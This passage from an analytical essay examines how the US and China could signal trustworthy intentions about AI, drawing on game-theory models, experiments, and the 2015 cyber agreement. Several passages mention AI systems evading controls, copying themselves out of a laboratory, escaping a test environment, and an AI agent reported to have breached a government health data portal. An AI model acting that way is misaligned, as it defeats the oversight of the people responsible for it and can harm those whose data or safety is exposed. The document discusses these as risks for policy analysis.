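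Others think China adapted by shifting from the army's easily detected hackers to more skilful ones at the Ministry of State Security, who chose fewer targets and hid better. Breaking into one service provider could give access to the networks of many of its clients, so the number of break-ins might fall even if the amount stolen did not. Security firms can also count only the break-ins they detect, so some of the apparent restraint may have been better concealment.

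The case for deliberate defection rests mainly on the campaign against service providers. If the American charges are accurate, hackers working with a Chinese ministry never stopped, so Beijing can't have been responding to the tariffs Trump imposed in 2018. But even this evidence can be disputed, because the promise forbade theft meant to help companies, and investigators who can show that a file was stolen may not be able to show whom it was for. Oye describes a similar problem in the Cold War, when the superpowers disagreed markedly about what would violate the terms of détente.

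The drop in hacking is also weak evidence of which type of government Beijing was, since an assurance type that valued the agreement and a defecting type that feared sanctions would both have cut back. Fear of sanctions is the more plausible explanation, given the structure of the bargain. Washington maintained that it didn't steal secrets for American companies, so by its own account its promise gave China nothing new. Beijing's main reward for complying was avoiding punishment, and that reward shrank once Washington imposed tariffs, partly over technology theft.

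The episode is therefore a poor guide to an AI pledge under which Beijing would gain from American restraint. It is more useful for judging a pledge under which China would give up something valuable to avoid punishment. Beijing could see a cap on training advanced models that way if Washington demanded the cap and kept its chip controls in place.

A sceptic may worry less about the breach than about how long it took to establish. More than two years passed before American officials publicly accused China of going beyond the 2015 agreement, and analysts still dispute what happened. American companies could absorb the losses in the meantime, but Washington could not wait that long if a secret lead in superintelligence were decisive.

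## What could show a government its rival's true payoffs?

Even if China had fully kept its 2015 promise on hacking, that wouldn't have shown Washington what Beijing wanted, because Beijing could have complied out of fear of sanctions. A government that prefers to defect may also comply for a while because it expects to gain more from a breach later.

An act is evidence about payoffs only if one type is more likely to do it than the other. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing is a defecting type, and can keep a pledge only if that chance is at most one third (the limit when the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0). By Bayes' rule, an act by Beijing is enough if a defecting type would be at most three quarters as likely to do it as an assurance type. If Washington starts at 60%, a defecting type must be at most one third as likely to do it, and at 80%, one eighth. Weak evidence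 can therefore be enough for a government that is close to trusting its rival, but it hardly affects one that is nearly sure its rival is hostile.

### Stakes that are neither trivial nor ruinous

A costly signal is an act that a defecting type would lose too much by imitating. Kydd argued that two assurance types can always find one, however little they trust each other, if they make a smaller decision before the larger one.

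Complying in the first round exposes a defecting type and an assurance type to the same loss if the rival cheats, but the defecting type also gives up the gain from cheating. An assurance type doesn't want that gain, so it is more willing to comply. If the first-round stakes are trivial, a defecting type complies too, because a small sacrifice gives it the chance to cheat when more is at stake. If being cheated would be ruinous, even an assurance type won't take the risk. When the stakes are between these extremes, only assurance types comply, so two assurance types can recognise each other by complying.

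The width of this middle range follows from the payoffs. Take the ones that Yoder and Haynes used (R = 2, T = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, with R and T swapped for a defecting type). Let t be the chance that the rival is an assurance type, and α (alpha) the size of the first-round stakes compared with the second. A defecting type that cheats at once gets 2αt and nothing later. If it complies first, it gets α(2t − 1) and then 2t from cheating in the second round. An assurance type gets α(3t − 1) + 2t by complying and αt by cheating. The types therefore behave differently when

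2t < α < 2t / (1 − 2t)

with no upper limit once t reaches one half. The upper figure is always larger than the lower one, which supports Kydd's claim, but the gap shrinks quickly as trust falls.

The claim also depends on how much a defecting type could gain by deception. In the earlier AI pledge example, a defecting type with T = 5 gains 3 by cheating a trusting rival in the second round, while an assurance type gains only 2 from mutual compliance. The last column of the table shows the same reasoning applied to those payoffs.

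| Chance that the rival is an assurance type | Stakes that separate the types, with Yoder and Haynes' payoffs | Stakes that separate the types, with the AI pledge's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 or more | 1 to 2 |
| 33% | 0.67 to 2 | 0.60 to 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 to 0.25 | None |

With the AI pledge's payoffs, no opening move separates the types once trust falls below about 29%. The defecting type then wants to reach the second round more than the assurance type does, so it will copy any opening move the assurance type would be willing to make. A longer series of steps might work better than two, but good faith becomes harder to prove as the gain from a successful deception grows.

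### Testing the argument on students

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model at Purdue University with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates. In each game, a computer paired two players at random. Each player knew their own type but only the probability (one third, one half or two thirds) that the other was benign, meaning an assurance type. They played a first round with stakes between 0.2 and 2 times those of the second. Each player then saw what the other had done, guessed the other's type for a 50-cent prize, said how sure they were, and played the second round. In that round, two benign players who both cooperated earned a dollar each, and a benign player who cooperated alone earned nothing.

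The results went in the direction Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in the first round were benign, compared with nearly 85% at the highest. Players trusted a cooperator more when cooperating had been risky. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

But the effects were much smaller than predicted. The model implied that benign pairs would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of odds and stakes. Their highest actual cooperation rate was just over 40% with all levels of trust pooled, and 54% when players knew that the other was probably benign. When the odds of a benign partner were only one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time at intermediate stakes, although Kydd had held that low initial trust shouldn't matter.

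Benign players defected in 43% of the first rounds in which cooperation was the better choice, and this caution cost them money. At two-thirds odds and stakes of 0.6, for example, a benign player could expect 91 cents from opening with cooperation and 65 cents from opening with defection. Players who defected in these rounds also learned less from a partner who cooperated. Their trust rose by 19 percentage points and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 25 points and 79% for players who had cooperated.

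Officials may reason better than students playing for a dollar, but their task is harder because nobody tells them the odds and they can't always see the rival's move. The experiment suggests that even a well-chosen signal will often persuade a suspicious government less than it should.

### When words carry information

Every government would like its rival to disarm, so even an aggressive one has a reason to claim to be peaceful. That makes the claim hard to believe when it is free to make and binds nobody, but Baliga and Sjöström found an exception. In the earlier example of their arms race, building alone gave an advantage of 0.05, the vulnerability was 1.1, and all costs of building were equally likely. Small doubts spread until every government built. Baliga and Sjöström then let both governments announce either "Dove" or "Hawk" before deciding whether to build.

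What a government announces depends on how much building would cost it:

- A "normal" government, with a high cost, says Dove and means it.
- A "very tough" one, with a low cost, also says Dove and then builds. All defecting types are in this group.
- A "fairly tough" one, with a cost in between, says Hawk.

If both say Hawk, neither builds. If only one does, both build.

The defecting type gains by lying, so it lies. The fairly tough government, which cares most about matching what its rival does, gains nothing by posing as a dove. Saying Hawk provokes more rivals into building, but the government always knows what they will do. In the example, the model's equations put 27% of governments in the very tough group, 11% in the fairly tough group and 62% in the normal group. A government whose cost is 0.3 loses 0.266 on average by saying Hawk. If it says Dove, it loses 0.269 by building against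 another dove and 0.330 by holding back.

The fairly tough governments' honesty is enough to stop fear from spreading. Once they have identified themselves, a normal government that hears "Dove" knows that its rival is either normal or very tough. There are no longer nervous governments in between that could push normal ones into building. In the example, neither side builds in 39% of cases, compared with none without talk. In another 33%, one government builds while the other trusts it. If defecting types make up 0.1% of governments instead of 5%, neither side builds in 82% of cases.

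Talk therefore helps only if defecting types are rare, and it is useless if both sides know they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The model also always has an equilibrium in which both governments ignore the messages. It is most useful as a warning against judging a rival's payoffs by its tone. A government that talks tough may be willing to hold back if its rival does. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Reagan, a hawk who later reached agreements. A defecting type, meanwhile, has a strong incentive to sound gentle.

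Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, also concluded that cheap talk can change beliefs about an adversary's intentions, using a model in which threatened states have more choices than backing down or standing firm. Powers and Strange (2023), in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, used a survey experiment to test how far American observers listen. They described a fast-growing, undemocratic country to 813 people working at American foreign policy think tanks and advocacy groups, and to 551 members of the public. Some respondents read that the country ran its foreign aid by accepted international standards, and others that it flouted them. Its leaders also said they were satisfied with their influence in global institutions in some versions, and dissatisfied in others.

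Among the professionals, 56% saw the country as a threat when it flouted the standards and 30% when it followed them. Statements of satisfaction lowered the figure by a further 15 points when the country behaved well, but had no detectable effect when it behaved badly. Only good conduct made respondents more willing to give the country a larger role in international institutions. But an ambitious government could easily run its aid well for 20 years. The experiment shows what reassures American experts, which a government that would defect may be able to copy.

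### A rival that may soon be unstoppable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) adapted signalling models to an extreme case, in which the United States is about to gain an AI system powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. A frightened rival might start a war to prevent this. They asked whether the United States could convince the rival that it would not use the advantage.

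The model has two players. State A, the future leader, is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A chooses how much to give up to send a signal. State B sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive war. If B does not attack, A gains the decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

The results depend on when A pays for the signal. Suppose, for illustration, that each side would lose 10 in a war, and that exploiting the advantage is worth 20 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. If A pays up front, regardless of what it does later (a sunk cost), the signal would have to cost at least 30 for an aggressive A to prefer war to pretending to be restrained. But a restrained A would prefer war to paying more than 10. No sunk cost can therefore separate the two types, because the aggressive type gains more from being left in peace. Costs that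 A pays later but can't avoid by behaving well ("installment costs") fail for the same reason.

A penalty that A incurs only if it exploits the advantage can work. If the penalty is 20 or more, even an aggressive A keeps its word. Both types accept the penalty, so B learns nothing about A's payoffs, but the penalty changes those payoffs and lowers T. The two types would choose differently only if an aggressive A feared being overtaken so much that it would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused.

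Such a penalty is hard to create. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state that dominates the world may not care about its reputation. A sum of money that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country made rich by AI. Leaders also change, so a restrained A may later turn aggressive. If B would lose 100 by being exploited, it should go to war once it sees more than a 10% chance of that change.

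Patell and Guest propose combining several measures, none of which they consider sufficient alone. Washington could appoint officials known for restraint, require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. A more speculative plan would put American AI chips in a country that Washington has little control over. American developers could use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise.

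Patell and Guest model the hardest case, in which A is certain to gain a decisive advantage. They point out that a real rival would doubt whether such an advantage is possible and whether America would get it, so less reassurance might be enough. They leave to future work commitments that bind more than one country, which would include an AI pledge between Washington and Beijing.

### AI signals that a defecting type could copy

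Even a government that would defect can easily publish a risk assessment. It loses nothing by warning that advanced AI might escape human control, and it may hope that the warning slows its rival. Foreign experts who can reproduce the assessment's tests will learn something about the danger, but not much about the publishing government's payoffs. They might still lower their own government's T by persuading it that winning alone is dangerous. As with Beijing's plans, an assessment that a government sends to its own ministries deserves more weight than one it publishes.

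A state gives up more when it puts binding rules on its own developers, provided the rules slow down the work that matters. A defecting type could make companies label AI-generated pictures with little delay to that work, but it would lose time if its best laboratories had to wait for an inspector before every large training run. Even then, it could secretly exempt a military project, or keep the rule until it was ready to win and then repeal it. Patell and Guest found this weakness in installment costs. A rule would be better evidence if it covered state laboratories and could be undone only by a new law. Congress can put such a rule into law, but Beijing would struggle to show that the party couldn't set one aside.

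A government's voluntary report of an AI accident that no outsider could have detected would be among the better signals of its payoffs. Reporting an accident that its rival would have found out about anyway reveals much less. Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, so a report of that breach from Washington would have revealed little, because even a defecting type loses little by admitting what is already public. A defecting type would be much more reluctant to describe an accident inside a closed laboratory, since the description would show how advanced the system was and how it failed. An assurance type would share some of that reluctance, so a government's silence would not show which type it is.

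A government that slows a visible project loses time, which is what a defecting type most wants to keep. A defecting type could still copy a two-week pause in a race it expects to last for years, and most of the American company pauses of 2026 were that short. A year-long pause would be hard to imitate in a close race, but easy for a government that had a long lead, lacked the chips to continue, or had a second, secret project. Patell and Guest note that inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the country to rule out a secret project. Without such checks, a very long pause could ruin an assurance type without hurting a defecting type that kept working in secret.

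A rival learns almost nothing when Washington keeps its export controls, because both types of government would keep them. Easing them reveals more, because Washington can't take back a chip once it is sold to China, although it could sell weaker chips just to keep Chinese companies dependent. China's concession on minerals was easier to reverse. According to DigiChina, Beijing suspended its rare earth controls only until November 2026, so a defecting type could have offered the same suspension and waited for it to end. Washington could send a strong signal by selling China the most advanced chips, but that might be ruinous if Beijing turned out to be a defecting type, because the sale would have lowered S, Washington's payoff when it cooperates and Beijing defects.

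### What the channel and the talks could teach

Setting up an incident channel and a dialogue required very little of the two governments, so their existence is weak evidence. The information each side shares through them could be stronger evidence. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), Bessent said each government is meant to report serious incidents with its own models. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents could be accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks using AI. Reports of accidents would reveal more about P. If Beijing reported that a model had behaved unexpectedly, American officials could ask what it had shut down, for how long, and who had given the order. The answers would show what Chinese leaders had given up to avoid losing control, which is better evidence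 of their fear than a speech.

How well companies report to their own government could also help reveal that government's payoffs. A government that worries about losing control needs to hear from its companies quickly, whether or not it plans to tell anyone else. If Chinese or American officials couldn't say what had happened in their own laboratories a week after an incident, that would suggest they had not made the danger a priority.

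Regular talks would let specialists compare how they test models. An engineer who has spent months trying to stop a system from evading its controls can discuss the failures in detail that someone who has only read about the problem can't. Each side could also describe the accident scenarios it has rehearsed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. A side that had prepared only for misfiring drones would reveal different fears from one that had prepared for a system copying itself out of a laboratory.

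In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before a crisis. Patell and Guest's reasoning supports this. Leaders' aims can change, so a reassurance loses value over time unless someone renews it. Frequent contact also lets a government find out whether its rival believes it, which would help correct second-order errors. Asking the rival is likely to work better than imagining its answer, given how badly perspective-taking did in the experiments.

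A suspicious observer can still find a less reassuring explanation for any of these signals. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon loosened its secrecy rules for AI-derived weapons, or updated its directive on autonomous weapons, a rival might conclude that new weapons were close. Beijing could attribute an American pause to a failed model, and Washington could attribute a Chinese pause to a lack of chips.

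An incident report could increase mistrust. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing is a defecting type, and Beijing then reports that an experimental model has escaped its test environment. If an assurance type would send such a report 50% of the time and a defecting type 20% of the time, Washington's estimate should fall to 21%. But an official who thinks the report is a cover story for an attack might believe a defecting type would send it 60% of the time, which would raise the estimate to 44%. As a safeguard, officials could write down, before any report arrives, how likely they think each type would be to send one. Those likelihoods could still be wrong, but officials couldn't choose them after the report to fit what they already believed about the sender.
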